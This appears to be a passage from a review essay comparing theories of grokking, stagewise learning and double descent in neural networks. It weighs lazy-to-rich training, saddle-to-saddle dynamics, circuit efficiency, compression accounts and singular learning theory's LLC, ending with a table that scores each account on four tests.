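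Kumar and colleagues controlled how lazy the training was by multiplying the network's output by a factor α. With a large α, the output can change enough to fit the data while the weights barely move. Raising α lengthened the delay before generalisation, and lowering it removed the delay. Changing α had the same effect in a transformer trained on modular addition and in a network trained on handwritten digits. However, the theory doesn't give the length of the delay or the exact number of examples needed.

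Chou and colleagues tested a strict version of this account, in which features don't improve until grokking begins. They measured feature quality by how robustly a linear readout could separate the answers. Depending on the task and network, roughly 20 to 80 per cent of the total improvement on training examples, and 5 to 50 per cent on test examples, came before grokking began. Feature learning was therefore slow, but it didn't start suddenly. Huang and Deng likewise note that whether the transition is sharp depends on the model. Chou and colleagues also found that delayed generalisation on handwritten digits disappeared under standard training, so the digits example may be a poor guide to grokking elsewhere.

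Later work combines lazy training with weight decay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes how the network quickly fits its training data, then slowly moves towards smaller weights while still fitting the data perfectly. Yuandong Tian's 2025 analysis of feature learning also builds on the lazy-to-rich picture. Cullen and colleagues use the same picture when they freeze the first layer of their memorising solution.

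*Position* (2025) connects grokking more closely to saddle-to-saddle dynamics. In simple layered linear models, the ratio of the starting weights to the target determines whether training is lazy or rich. The same ratio appears as w₀/s in the formula for the two modes. A small ratio produces long plateaus, while a large one can produce grokking. Stagewise learning and grokking may thus result from small and large values of the same ratio, although this doesn't explain double descent.

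### Competitors or a missing half?

Circuit efficiency competes with SLT most directly, because both rank solutions that fit the training data. The free energy multiplies the loss by n, so the weight decay penalty, (η/2) times the sum of squared weights, must also be multiplied by n, and it then grows much faster than the LLC term, λ log n. With fixed weight decay and enough data, weight size therefore matters more than degeneracy. For example, suppose η = 0.001 and two solutions differ by 100 in their sums of squared weights and by 10 in their LLCs. At n = 2,000, their weight decay terms differ by 100 and their LLC terms by 76. At n = 20,000, the differences are 1,000 and 99.

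SLT could also accommodate ungrokking if the LLC of a memorising solution grows with the training set while that of the general rule stays the same. The two LLCs would then be equal at some dataset size. An experimenter could test SLT against the circuit-efficiency account by finding this size and the size at which the circuits are equally efficient, then checking which is closer to the ungrokking threshold.

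Lazy-to-rich training could provide the account of training dynamics that SLT lacks. In many networks, multiplying every weight by a constant multiplies the output by some power of that constant. Apart from the initial output, which Kumar and colleagues subtract, changing the output scale α in such a network is equivalent to rescaling the weights. Every solution therefore keeps its LLC, yet the delay before the network generalizes can be long or absent depending on α. This means the LLC can't determine whether the network groks, although it could still help determine which solution training ends at.

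Kumar and colleagues' network for addition modulo 23 would be a good test of that possibility, because its weights grow during grokking and larger weights tend to raise LLC estimates. If the estimate fell anyway, shrinking weights could not be the reason, and the fall would be evidence for SLT that circuit efficiency cannot explain. If the estimate rose, a fall in LLC would no longer look like a general feature of grokking.

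Saddle-to-saddle dynamics and SLT often predict the same order of stages, because recruiting a unit usually lowers the loss and raises the LLC. The stepwise increases in the LLC of Chen and colleagues' autoencoder are therefore consistent with both theories. Changing the starting weights can help distinguish them, because it may remove the stages while leaving the posterior unchanged. This favours saddle-to-saddle dynamics as the explanation of when stages occur.

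Another kind of rival theory keeps SLT's trade-off between fit and complexity but measures complexity differently. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add the length of a description of the model to the length of a description of the data given that model. As the training set grows, a network should give up a simple shortcut for a more complex feature once doing so shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the model. Networks trained on a partly synthetic benchmark changed features in the same order as ideal compressors. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) applies another measure, the number of parameters a network effectively uses on training and test inputs, to both double descent and grokking. Evidence for a trade-off between fit and complexity therefore does not necessarily support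 the LLC as the measure of complexity.

### The four tests applied to the rivals

| Account | Derivation | Constraint | Mutual support | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning speeds | Weak: the speeds and success rates are inputs | Weak: can fit most curves | Grokking over time suggested grokking over model size | Changing layers' learning rates affects both phenomena |
| Circuit competition | Partial: the dip follows from two measured curves | No dip above the crossing | Data needed to grok help locate the dip | A harder rule deepens the dip |
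| Saddle-to-saddle | Strong for simple networks with small starting weights | Simpler solutions come first | Only between stages | Starting weights, width and data change plateaus as predicted |
| Lazy-to-rich | Partial: gives a delay but not its length | No delay if useful features form early | Possible link to stages through starting weights | Output scale lengthens or removes the delay |
| Circuit efficiency | Partial: gives the final solution but assumes slow learning | Ungrokking only below a critical size | Only between grokking and its reversal | Removing data reverses grokking |

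Competition between circuits is the theory whose explanations of different phenomena best support each other. If experimenters know how many examples networks of each width need to grok, and how many they can memorise, they can predict where double descent will appear as width increases. SLT has no comparable link between grokking and double descent. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics gives the best derivation, but only of stagewise learning.

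None of these five accounts derives the peak in test error that appears as training examples are added. The best explanation of that peak still comes from linear regression.
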